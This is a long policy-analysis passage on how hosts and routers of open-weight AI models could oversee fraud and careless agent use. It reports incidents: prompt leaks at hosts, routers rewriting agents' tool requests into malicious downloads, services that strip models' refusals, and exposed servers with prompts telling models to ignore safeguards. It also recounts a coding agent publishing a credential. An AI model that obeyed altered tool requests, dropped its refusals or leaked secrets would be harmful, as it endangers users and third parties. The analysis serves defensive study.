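APT28 probably used stolen Hugging Face tokens, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. A token gives access to whoever holds it. Even if Hugging Face had checked every customer's passport at sign-up, its records would have led investigators to the people whose tokens were stolen. A host that verifies its customers' identities can therefore still be wrong about who is using an account.

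Account theft can also cost the owner money. Like DeepInfra, OpenRouter holds customers responsible for unauthorised use of their accounts, unless OpenRouter's own breach of the terms directly caused it. Customers must also report a theft promptly, which they can do only if they notice it. The host might notice first if there is a sudden change in how the account is used.

Malware that calls a hosted model has to carry or fetch a key, so an attacker using a stolen key loses access to the model if the host cancels it. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* reports that researchers at the security company SentinelOne used this dependence on keys to search for such malware. They found more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys in a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, according to SentinelOne's *LABScon25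 Replay*. Most of the samples were ordinary programs whose makers had left a key inside by mistake, which suggests that keys are easy for thieves to find.

This gives hosts an advantage over someone who only publishes weights. Hugging Face can't recall a copy of Qwen from a hacker's own computer, but it can cancel a token and disable every copy of the malware that depends on that token. Because there are about 270 tokens, Hugging Face would have to find and cancel most of them to stop the malware from working.

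In 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described Android malware that calls Gemini and lets its operators replace the API key remotely, without reinstalling anything on the victim's phone. Cancelling one key would interrupt the malware only until the operators supplied another.

### Does anyone get banned for carelessness?

All the cases so far involve crime, spying or breaches of access rules. If a company suspended a customer for supervising an agent badly, that would be a different kind of evidence, because it would show that the company sees careless delegation as something it should act on.

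A partial example is the forum post *Gemini API Access Restricted*, in which a person who had used Google Cloud for about ten years complains of losing access to Gemini while running OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. The user suspected that the agent's automated requests or an accidental rule violation had triggered the ban. The user had written to Google and received no reply in about two weeks.

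This is weak evidence. Nobody has confirmed the story, and the user was guessing at the cause. They had tried a second way of logging in, so Google might have objected to how the agent connected and not to how much freedom it had. Google was also enforcing rules for its own closed model, so the post isn't evidence about hosts of open-weight models. If the user's guess was right, Google's response was a poor way to handle carelessness, because a customer who doesn't know what they did wrong can't correct it and may simply connect the same agent to another model.

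Bans are a poor response to this problem, because closing the account doesn't bring the files back and might stop the agent from helping to restore them. OpenRouter can limit accounts, so it could instead pause the agent and warn the owner.

OpenRouter could warn customers without verifying their identity. An email address is enough to reach an honest customer who reads their email, though it reveals very little about a fraudster. Email works less well when the account belongs to an app's developer, who would have to work out which user's agent was responsible and pass the warning on before the agent finished.

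## Can the hosts themselves be trusted with this role?

A host can't oversee agents without reading the data they send, which often includes passwords and private documents. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published evidence that outsiders had been reading prompts sent to several AI hosts. The hosts that responded in public blamed break-ins and mistakes. Those are more forgivable than spying, but still a reason to hesitate before asking hosts to collect more data.

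### How a planted secret exposes a leak

From July to November, a team led by Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore, sent nearly two million prompts to AI companies, including through OpenRouter. According to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*, the prompts contained "canaries", fake secrets that no legitimate system would use. The canaries included one-time web links, fake logins and working keys to empty AWS accounts.

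Moore put each secret in only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. Suppose one of those requests contains an AWS key that exists nowhere else, and a stranger tries the key six hours later. Unless Dragos itself leaked the key, the stranger must have got it from that prompt or a copy of it. Dragos can then look up when it sent the prompt, to which model and by which route. A single use is enough to show a leak because nobody could guess the key. This is much stronger evidence than a flag from a misuse filter, since most of those flags may be false alarms.

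The test can't prove that a host is safe, since someone who reads or stores a prompt without using the secret leaves no trace. If a request passes through several companies, the test can show that data leaked along the way but not where. Moore narrowed this down by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and comparing the results. In one case, the thieves had copied requests that the provider rejected before the model received them, so Moore concluded that someone was copying data at the entrance to the provider's systems.

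Dragos found signs of break-ins at at least three hosting providers. In the worst of these, attackers stole about 200 AWS keys, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They looked for stored files and passwords, and tried to enable AI models at the account owner's expense.

Some of the leaks happened without a break-in. Several resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Other companies appeared to ignore customers' privacy settings, including zero data retention.

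### What the companies said

OpenRouter said that nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three hosts, notified customers who might be affected and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. (An endpoint here is one model as offered by one host.)

Reports conflict on which hosts OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO, citing OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer, names Together AI, Phala and Novita. The Chinese site IT之家 names the same three but also relies on BleepingComputer, so it adds little independent support. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three removed hosts. It adds that Together AI, Phala and Novita had published disclosures, but that nothing in the report linked the disclosures to the removals.

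Together AI, Phala and Novita are the most likely candidates, but the conflict is unresolved. They may not be the three hosts where Dragos found signs of a break-in, because Novita described a routing mistake.

| Company | Requests affected | Dates | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | Samples from MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | Mainly June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14 | An outsider used a leaked credential to download stored prompts |
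| Phala | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, sent through OpenRouter | October 21 to 22, possibly until November 8 | An attacker broke into a server that was processing requests |
| Novita | Some requests to MiniMax models | May 28 to November 11 | A configuration error sent requests to MiniMax's own service |

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) describes the affected data as a subset of the prompts customers sent in June and July. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected the samples for routine software testing and kept them in a private Hugging Face repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code on GitHub. An outsider found the credential and downloaded the samples, which included five of the researchers' decoys. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential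 exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts.

If nobody reviewed the agent's change before it became public, the host delegated carelessly. Together AI presumably knows more about AI than most of its customers, yet its agent accidentally exposed their data.

Phala sells protected hardware that is supposed to keep even the host from reading prompts, and its *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* offers customers signed receipts to "verify private inference". The attacker still obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines.

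Another host, NEAR AI, explained how this kind of protection can fail. On November 8 an attacker broke into one of its servers through a flaw in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker could have viewed requests as the server processed them, including those in "confidential mode". NEAR AI said that protected hardware keeps the operator out but doesn't protect against flaws in the software running inside it.

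For more than five months, Novita mistakenly sent some customers' requests to MiniMax, the model's Chinese developer, while those customers thought Novita was running the model itself. Atlas Cloud, an American company, forwarded requests to MiniMax on purpose. BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns* reports that Atlas Cloud chose MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep the data out of China. Atlas Cloud has since stopped forwarding requests and has advised customers to treat any secrets they sent as exposed.

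Dragos noticed that links in prompts sent to MiniMax were opened two or three days later from a connection in Singapore. This happened to more than half of the requests sent to MiniMax's models from July to October, and to about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. It didn't happen when other companies ran the models on their own machines, which supports using an independent host to keep data away from a developer.

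MiniMax said its security system had collected the links and opened some of them to check for threats. If so, a safeguard caused the leak. But a link scanner wouldn't obviously explain why one private link appeared weeks later in a channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat app, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. ENTER.CO's *La IA china MiniMax abrió enlaces privados enviados en prompts* points out that MiniMax didn't address this in its statement.

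### The risk of keeping prompts

Hosts can monitor use better if they store prompts, but stored prompts are worth stealing. Together AI's samples came mainly from four days. An abuse log covering every customer for thirty days would be much more valuable to a thief.

Companies that run closed models disagree about whether they need to keep data logs. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic told customers it would require data from its most capable models to be stored for thirty days, though it expected the decision to be unpopular. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system meant to catch misuse spread over several conversations while promising zero retention. If the system works, hosts could copy the idea, although a small host may not have the staff to build it.

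Deleting prompts prevents only some leaks, but it does limit how far back a thief can look. It would have prevented Together AI's leak, because there would have been no samples to download. It wouldn't have stopped Phala's attacker, who broke into a server that was handling live requests, or Novita's mistake, which sent prompts to another company before anyone could delete them.

A host can also screen every request but store only the content it flags. OpenRouter planned to start doing this for child sexual abuse material on October 27, 2026, even for requests with zero retention, and to keep the flagged content for review and reporting. The same approach could work for other serious crimes, though a fraud filter would make many more mistakes and so store many more innocent conversations.

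Hosts also hold their customers' keys to other services. The security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported incidents between October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One of them, Fireworks AI, said someone had used internal credentials to reach settings where customers may keep passwords and keys, in a limited number of accounts. It found no evidence that the intruder had read prompts.

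Wiz traced two companies' keys after thieves stole them from one of the platforms. One key was used to make about 800,000 calls to Amazon Bedrock in thirty hours, and roughly 90% succeeded. Thieves also resell such keys, so a poorly secured platform can let criminals use models in an honest customer's name.

### When a router tests its hosts

OpenRouter used to rely on hosts' own statements about what they stored. It now says it will permanently use canaries to check whether hosts leak requests or forward them elsewhere, and that endpoints must pass validation before they get the zero-retention label back. Tangle, a smaller gateway, has a more cautious rule, described in its documentation, *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*. It never gives zero-retention traffic to some of its operators because it can't verify where they send requests.

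Removal from OpenRouter is a serious threat to a host. OpenRouter handled about 115 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in the week to September 6, according to a reading of its public chart in 一色's *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超*. It loses little by dropping a host, because it can move customers to another one without asking them to change anything. The dropped host can still sell to customers directly, but losing this traffic gives it a strong reason to fix the problem.

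OpenRouter used this power to protect customers' data. It could test hosts' oversight of agents in much the same way, by sending each host a request to write a message to pensioners that poses as their bank, or a tool request to break into a server that OpenRouter owns, and recording which hosts block the request or raise an alarm. It has not announced any such tests, and it has less incentive to run them than to protect data, because few customers will leave over a host that is too permissive with other people's agents, while customers do leave a router that leaks their passwords.

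OpenRouter has new tests, but it says in its privacy policy that it does not control, and is not responsible for, how models handle what customers send.

Somebody also has to test the routers. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 28 paid and 400 free routers. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool requests (about 2% of the routers tested), and 17 free ones used AWS credentials that the researchers had planted (about 4%). Many of the free routers are probably obscure services that a business would never choose. But agents make the attack easy. If the accounting firm's model returns a request to list a folder, a malicious router can change it into a request to download and run a program. The agent's program will carry out the altered request because its format is still valid.

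One router behaved normally for 50 requests before it started changing instructions, so a short test would have missed it. Another targeted only sessions that ran commands without approval from a person, who might have noticed a strange download. Nothing in the chain currently lets the customer check that the tool request they receive is the one the model wrote.

### Does the host run the model it names?

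A model's trained refusals and its developer's safety tests are specific to one set of weights, so they may no longer apply if a host quietly runs a different model or a changed copy. Ansari lists a company lying about which model it runs as one of the threats to oversight. *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a warning from Okta's researchers that unofficial resellers may advertise an expensive model and deliver a cheaper one, but this is a warning about closed models and not a measurement.

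An honest host may also change a model to save money, usually by quantising it, which means storing its parameters at lower precision. Developers often publish parameters as 16-bit numbers, which can take 65,536 values. An 8-bit number can take 256, and a 4-bit number only 16.

Suppose a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7. With 4 bits, the host can round each parameter to the nearest of 16 values spaced 0.1 apart, so 0.337 becomes 0.3. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model with 100 billion parameters from 200 gigabytes to about 50, so it needs fewer chips.

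Serving a model at lower precision isn't deceptive if the host says so. Together AI, for example, lists one model as "GLM 5.1 FP4", where FP4 is a 4-bit format. The effect on quality also seems modest. Willison (2026) relays Sam Rose's test of a small Qwen model, in which going from 16 bits to 8 caused almost no loss in quality. At 4 bits, the model kept about 90% of its quality, depending on the measure.

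### Comparing an API with a reference copy

Customers can't see a host's weights, so they have to compare the host's answers with those of a reference copy. They need many answers, because a model normally gives different answers to the same prompt. Outsiders can do this with an open-weight model, since anyone can run the published weights.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) set out such a test in *Model Equality Testing*. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to the reference copy, collects several replies from each, and scores how similar the texts are. The test combines the scores into one number, the squared "maximum mean discrepancy":

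MMD² = (average similarity within the API's replies) + (average similarity within the reference replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, replies should be as similar across the groups as within them, so the result should be close to zero. For example, if the average similarity is 0.6 both within and across the groups, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.6 = 0. If the similarity across the groups is only 0.5, the result rises to 0.2.

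To check whether 0.2 could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the number, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If 0.2 is larger than 95% of the shuffled results, the API is probably serving something different.

With an average of only ten replies per prompt, the test typically caught about three in four of the altered models Gao and colleagues tried it on (median power 77.4%). In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If the test wrongly failed one unaltered endpoint in twenty, chance would explain only one or two of those 11.

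The models are old and the hosts may have changed, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is today. It also doesn't show why an endpoint differs. The host may have quantised the model, fine-tuned it, added a hidden watermark or made a mistake. A host that added a good safety filter could also fail, because its blocked replies would differ from the reference copy's.

### Differences that matter for agents

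More recent comparisons mostly measure ability. In a press release, Novita AI (2026) cites scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for gpt-oss-120b on different hosts. Novita came first on difficult science questions, with 79.0%, and fifth on following instructions, within 0.8 points of the best. Hosts advertise their good results, which are of little use for judging the worst hosts. High scores are also no evidence that a host handles data properly, since Novita was sending some MiniMax requests to the wrong company within weeks of the announcement.

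Hosts' disclosures are hard to judge too. In the comments on the LessWrong post *not pinning your openrouter provider might invalidate your …*, one person says they used Claude to check how ten companies report what they serve and found gaps in all ten. Another commenter calls the audit "slop", partly because it marked Anthropic down for not guaranteeing in writing that its weights stay fixed. The lack of such a guarantee is weak evidence that a company swaps models.

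None of these comparisons measures whether a model refuses the same requests on different hosts. A tester could check this without much difficulty by sending a hundred harmful requests to the reference copy and to each host, then counting refusals. If the reference copy refused 90 and a host's copy refused 80, the difference would be only borderline statistically significant, so the tester would want several hundred requests to be confident. Extra refusals could come from the host's own filters, but that matters little here because a fraudster has to get past both the model and the filters.

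Small losses in ability may matter more for careless delegation. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model handles 99.5% of an agent's steps correctly and a quantised copy handles 99%. Over thirty independent steps, the chance of at least one mistake would rise from 14% to 26%. In a chat, someone might notice the mistake and ask again. An agent clearing out a shared drive with nobody watching might delete the wrong folder.

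If OpenRouter switches hosts partway through a job, the agent may also use more than one copy of the model. The agent's owner can prevent this by naming a single host, but then the agent stops if that host goes down.

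## If one host refuses, where else can the user go?

When a host blocks a customer, the customer can usually buy the same model from another host within minutes. Most hosts accept requests in a similar format, so an agent's owner only has to open a new account and change the address and key in the agent's settings. If other hosts also refuse, some services advertise models that refuse less. After that, the customer can rent GPUs, run the model on their own hardware or illegally use someone else's. A strict host therefore prevents harm only if some people give up before they find an alternative that works.

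### Another ordinary host

A customer who uses a router such as OpenRouter may not need a new account, because the router tries another host when a request fails. If a host blocked the accounting firm's agent by returning an error, and the router treated that error as a failure, it might send the same request to the next host, and the employee might never learn that the first host had refused. If the model itself declines in an ordinary reply, the router doesn't retry, because the request hasn't failed.

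OpenRouter also prefers hosts with low failure rates. If blocked requests count as failures, a strict host would lose traffic from all of OpenRouter's customers, including those it never blocks. Hosts and routers could avoid both problems by agreeing on a separate error code for safety blocks. The router would neither retry those requests nor count them against the host.

Competition also discourages strictness because legitimate customers may leave a host whose filter interrupts their work. Suppose two hosts sell the same model at the same price, but one runs a filter that wrongly stops one agent session in a thousand. A company running 50,000 sessions a month would have about fifty jobs interrupted by that filter, which is a good reason to switch to the other host. The people the filter protects from fraud, such as pensioners, aren't customers of either host, so they can't reward the stricter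 one.

Hosts have a stronger incentive to guard against careless delegation, because customers who supervise an agent badly often suffer the damage themselves. A host could advertise that it pauses an agent before a large deletion, and some businesses would probably choose that host for the same reason they pay for backups.

### Services that advertise fewer refusals

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells access to open-weight models after removing most of their tendency to refuse requests. In August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and said this version would do offensive hacking work that other models refuse, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.

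Abliteration's service is inexpensive. Its web page for an earlier model, *abliterated-model*, listed a price of about $5 per million tokens in March 2026, counting both prompts and replies. At that price, 10,000 fraudulent messages would cost about $25 if each took 500 tokens including the prompt. Running an agent that sends 12 requests of 8,000 tokens each would cost about 50 cents.

By default, Abliteration doesn't keep prompts or replies, though it does keep operational data such as token counts and times. It had not introduced robust identity verification by September, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Neither fact is unusual for a host, but Abliteration has also removed most of the refusals trained into the model, which customers of an ordinary host still have to get past.

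Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*, reports that the company added a less expensive model on October 23, based on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and also with zero retention. That same week, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, which made a cheap model that doesn't refuse hacking requests unusually useful to criminals. Wright also relays TechCrunch's finding that Abliteration's AI agreed to write code to steal passwords from the Chrome browser and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. This finding doesn't establish that the code or the biology was correct.

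Even Abliteration's models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, a spokesperson told Gizmodo. The company also offers customers a moderation layer for setting their own rules, and says it is working on preventing violence. So it can evidently restrict its models, and has chosen to do so for only a few kinds of content.

It justifies the service by arguing that defenders need to imitate attackers. One of its founders told TechCrunch that he wants defenders to "move as fast as possible". SC Media notes that some security companies find such models valuable for simulated attacks, while others prefer to fine-tune ordinary ones. The argument has some merit, since closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate July's break-in.

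But Hugging Face then did the work with GLM 5.2 on its own infrastructure, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The article doesn't suggest that anyone had removed the model's safeguards first. If Hugging Face used the standard version, the case shows only that defenders need models with fewer mistaken refusals, not that they need a model that hardly refuses at all.

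Careless users have little reason to look for such a service, because no model refused them in the first place.

### Downloading the weights

A user who wants to avoid hosts altogether needs a copy of the weights, and the obvious place to get one is Hugging Face. Its content policy is therefore one of the few private rules that can affect people who self-host, though only before they download the weights.

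According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face's policy restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to systems, and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Hugging Face can act on clear violations immediately. It can also moderate material outside the listed categories case by case, and ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no criteria for doing so. Hugging Face therefore has plenty of power to remove a model.

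The word "designed" makes the policy hard to apply to models that don't refuse requests. Such a model will write malware, but it will also answer a nurse's question about overdoses, and the person who uploaded it may not have had either use in mind.

In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that Hugging Face applied the policy unevenly. In July, Hugging Face offered more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. In early October, it took down a modified copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. But as of November 11, the same uploader still had another unrestricted GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

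Hugging Face may have treated the two models differently because of their labels. The removed model announced a forbidden purpose and the remaining one did not, even if both would do the same things. Judging by labels would be a poor safeguard, since an uploader could get around it by changing a name. It also wouldn't explain why Stokel-Walker found models from other uploaders that openly advertise offensive hacking, including one whose makers say they tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer his questions about why it removed one model and left the others. It may just act on the complaints it receives.

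Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone copies with the safeguards already removed is a different matter. Taking those copies down would mostly deter people who lack the skill or patience to make their own.

Hugging Face's partner Protect AI scans uploaded models for malicious code that could damage the downloader's computer, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. A model that writes malware for use against other people could still pass the scan, because its own files may contain no malicious code.

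### Renting GPUs

A user with the weights still needs a machine that can hold them, and the largest open-weight models are too big for almost anyone's computer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot published the model's weights on July 27, 2026, according to Just Security.

At 4 bits (half a byte) each, the 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. The machine also needs memory for the conversations it is processing, and an agent's conversations get long.

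Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten would barely hold the weights. Rental firms commonly offer GPUs in servers of eight, so the customer would need two servers. The newer B300 has 288 gigabytes, so one server of eight has about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves some 900 gigabytes free after the weights are loaded.

Rental prices change often, but at an assumed $5 per GPU per hour, the B300 server would cost $40 an hour, $960 a day or about $29,000 a month, even if the agent was idle. At Abliteration's price of $5 per million tokens, $960 would buy 192 million tokens. A host can charge so little because it keeps the machine busy with many customers at once, so a person who wants one agent for one afternoon pays much more by renting a server.

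The rental price would hardly matter to a government's hackers, but it would be a problem for most students, and a four-person accounting firm would never consider renting. Renting also takes some technical skill and usually leaves a name and payment details with the rental firm.

Smaller models are much cheaper to run on rented GPUs. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single GPU. At the same assumed price, four hours on that GPU would cost $20.

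### Running a model at home

| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights at 4 bits | A machine that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | A server with eight B300 GPUs |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 32 billion | 16 GB | A gaming PC with a 32 GB graphics card |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |

The research organisation Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best available anywhere 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500 at the time. Holding K3 in memory would take 44 of these cards, which would cost about $110,000, and connecting them would take substantial work.

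One example in its data is EXAONE 4.0 32B, which LG AI Research released in July 2025. It scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024, when it was among the strongest models in the world. So that level of performance took about seven months to reach a gaming PC, at least on this test.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Its model data also end in August 2025. In a more recent Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. But those open models may need a server like K3's, so this figure doesn't show how soon the same ability will fit on one card.

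The models that can run on a laptop have improved as well. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, compares the best open-weight model at the time that could run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, was 10 in May 2024 and 47 two years later. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but nothing suggests that a score of 20 means twice the intelligence of a score of 10.

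The newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, also fits on the laptop only after heavy compression, partly to 2 bits per parameter. If the score of 47 comes from the uncompressed model, the laptop version is probably worse. Still, the progress seems real. GitButler's *Local Model Performance on an M5 Max* compared six local models with frontier models on coding tasks, using a 2026 laptop with the same amount of memory. The author thought the local models did surprisingly well. But these laptops are expensive, and most offices don't have one.

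Whether an older or weaker model is good enough depends on the task. Writing polite fraudulent messages in a bank's name doesn't require the best model of 2026, and neither does deleting folders. Breaking into a well-defended network is harder. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. An attacker who needs that level of skill may not get it from a 9-billion-parameter model on a laptop. Hosts therefore have the most control over tasks that need the largest models, until smaller ones catch up.

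Some people leave hosts for reasons other than a refusal. The YouTuber PewDiePie has released Ajax, a modified Qwen3.5-9B for an always-on home agent that handles its owner's email and calendar. Tom's Hardware's *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* describes it as private, with its refusals removed, though PewDiePie says he made an exception for harm to oneself or others.

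Keeping email off other companies' servers is sensible, especially after the leaks that Dragos found. But a model that seldom refuses may be more vulnerable to prompt injection when it reads strangers' emails. Ajax is also small, so it may make more mistakes, and it has no host to notice a problem and email the owner.

### Using someone else's computer

Self-hosting can also make a model available to strangers. By default, Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, and unless the owner adds a password or a firewall, anyone can then use the model for free.

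The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for such servers over 293 days and published the results in January 2026. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. Most appeared only briefly, and about 36% were seen exactly once. The 13% seen more than 100 times, roughly 23,000 servers, accounted for nearly 76% of the observations.

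The smaller number is more informative because a refused user who wants to run an agent needs a server that will still be online the next day. The larger number may also include some computers more than once, because home internet connections often change address and a scan can mistake the new address for a new machine. SentinelOne identifies an even more useful group of 5,000 capable servers, which were online 87% of the time on average.

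Over 48% of the servers advertised support for tool calling. SentinelOne takes this to mean that they can execute code and reach other systems, but that probably goes too far, since a separate program has to carry out a model's tool requests. Many owners may have downloaded a model with this feature without ever connecting it to anything. However, a stranger who brings their own agent program only needs a model that supports tool requests, so by that measure nearly half of the servers could run an agent.

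The researchers found less direct evidence of misuse. They counted at least 201 servers with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, they could see the system instructions of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity. That is about 2% of all the models observed. The share may be higher or lower among the models whose instructions they couldn't see.

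These servers are a poor substitute for a host in some ways. They mostly run small models, most commonly ones with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the owner can switch the machine off at any time. But a spammer can make do with a small model, and the owner pays for the electricity.

Exposed servers are also hard to take down. A host can close an account, but shutting off access to a server on a home computer requires finding the owner and persuading them to change a setting. SentinelOne found about a third of the servers on telecom and residential networks and another third with large cloud companies, which could at least contact the customer. It couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

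A person who leaves one of these servers open has probably been careless rather than malicious, and may expose private data as well as lose electricity. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama that let anyone read parts of an exposed server's memory, including passwords for other services and other users' conversations. NewMaxx (2026) reports Cyera's estimate that about 300,000 servers were exposed at the time. Cyera may have used a different method from SentinelOne, so its estimate doesn't show that the number had grown. Ollama had fixed the flaw in February, but according to NewMaxx, the release notes didn't describe the fix as a security update, so many owners didn't realise they should install it. Commercial hosts have staff who are supposed to keep up with security problems, though NEAR AI's break-in shows that hosts have similar trouble.

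### How much use passes through hosts?

A host's strictness matters more if most people use hosts instead of running models on their own computers. Hosts and routers can count their own traffic, but nobody can count use on private computers. As Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains, a model running locally doesn't need the internet, and its developer can't see what anyone asks it. That leaves anecdotes, such as a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room that someone had used an uncensored model to plan a bombing. The claim could be an empty boast, and it doesn't show how common the practice is.

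OpenRouter's public chart is one of the better sources on hosted use, but it is biased. It includes closed models as well as open ones, and leaves out customers who go directly to Together AI or Amazon. Router users probably also like switching models more than most customers do. The chart measures tokens, so one busy company can outweigh thousands of occasional users.

The chart allows a rough comparison with the exposed servers. If all 23,000 persistent servers ran day and night, each producing a guessed 30 tokens a second, they would produce about 420 billion tokens a week. OpenRouter handled about 115 trillion in the first week of September, some 275 times as many. Much of that total is text that agents send repeatedly, but even if only a twentieth of it were new replies, OpenRouter would produce nearly 14 times as much as the servers.

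So a single router probably handles far more text than the exposed servers do. This comparison doesn't show how much use passes through hosts overall, because most private servers are presumably not exposed, and companies may make heavy use of models they run on their own clusters. Hosts probably still handle a large share of open-weight use, perhaps most of it. Malicious users may rely on hosts less, since they have more reason to avoid a company that could be watching.

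### How many people would a strict host stop?

A simple formula shows how the exits limit what hosts can achieve:

share stopped = share using covered hosts × chance of detection × share who give up

"Covered hosts" apply some safeguard, such as a filter or a required confirmation. The formula and numbers below are illustrative. Suppose 70% of the people doing something dangerous use a covered host, the host detects 30% of them, and half of those detected give up when the host blocks them. Then 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105, so the safeguard makes about 10% of all the people doing something dangerous give up.

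The result is only 10%, even though each input seemed reasonable, because the factors are multiplied together. Improving only one of them has a limited effect. Even if every host adopted the safeguard and nobody self-hosted, the result would rise only to 15%.

The formula leaves out that people who don't give up may move to another covered host and get caught again. If the chances are the same each time, including them raises the total only slightly, from 10.5% to 0.105 / (1 − 0.105), or about 12%. The formula also leaves out how detection depends on the period. If a host catches 30% of fraudsters in a month, it will catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, in three months, provided each month is an independent chance.

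The three factors also affect one another. A determined fraudster will look for a host without the safeguard, so the first share should be lower for him than for customers in general. If more hosts adopt the safeguard, users have fewer easy alternatives, so more of them may give up. A law that bound all hosts could therefore raise two of the factors at once.

| Invented case | Uses a covered host | Detected | Gives up | Stopped |
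|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 70% | 30% | 50% | 10.5% |
| Determined fraudster | 40% | 30% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Careless user | 80% | 10% | 80% | 6.4% |
| Careless user whose agent reports its permissions | 80% | 40% | 80% | 25.6% |

In the last two cases, the careless users are willing to change what they're doing, but the host has trouble recognising them because it can't see what an agent's login allows. The host could warn far more of these users if agent programs reported, for example, that a login could delete every client's files. Honest users have no reason to hide this information, though a fraudster could make a program report it falsely.

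The formula also counts every user who continues after being refused as a failure. This is slightly too harsh, because someone who moves to a weaker model or spends a month setting up a server may do less harm in the meantime.

### Do careless users give up more easily?

There are good reasons for the table's assumption that careless users give up much more readily than fraudsters. The fraudster already knows that his plan is harmful, so he learns from a block only that this host has noticed. Finding another host may also be worth a lot of money to him. The accounting firm's employee wanted some free disk space, which isn't worth setting up a server for. The employee might also learn something new from a warning, such as that the agent can delete the tax records, which neither the employee nor the host wants.

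The evidence mostly suggests that determined users come back or go elsewhere. The operator of the platform for life scientists that Anthropic banned came back within days. Under pressure from payment processors, the model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models made to imitate real people. Its users organised on Discord to save the models, and 404 Media found 5,000 of them that the users had uploaded again to Hugging Face. Users who gave up left no similar trace, so we can't tell from this case what share did.

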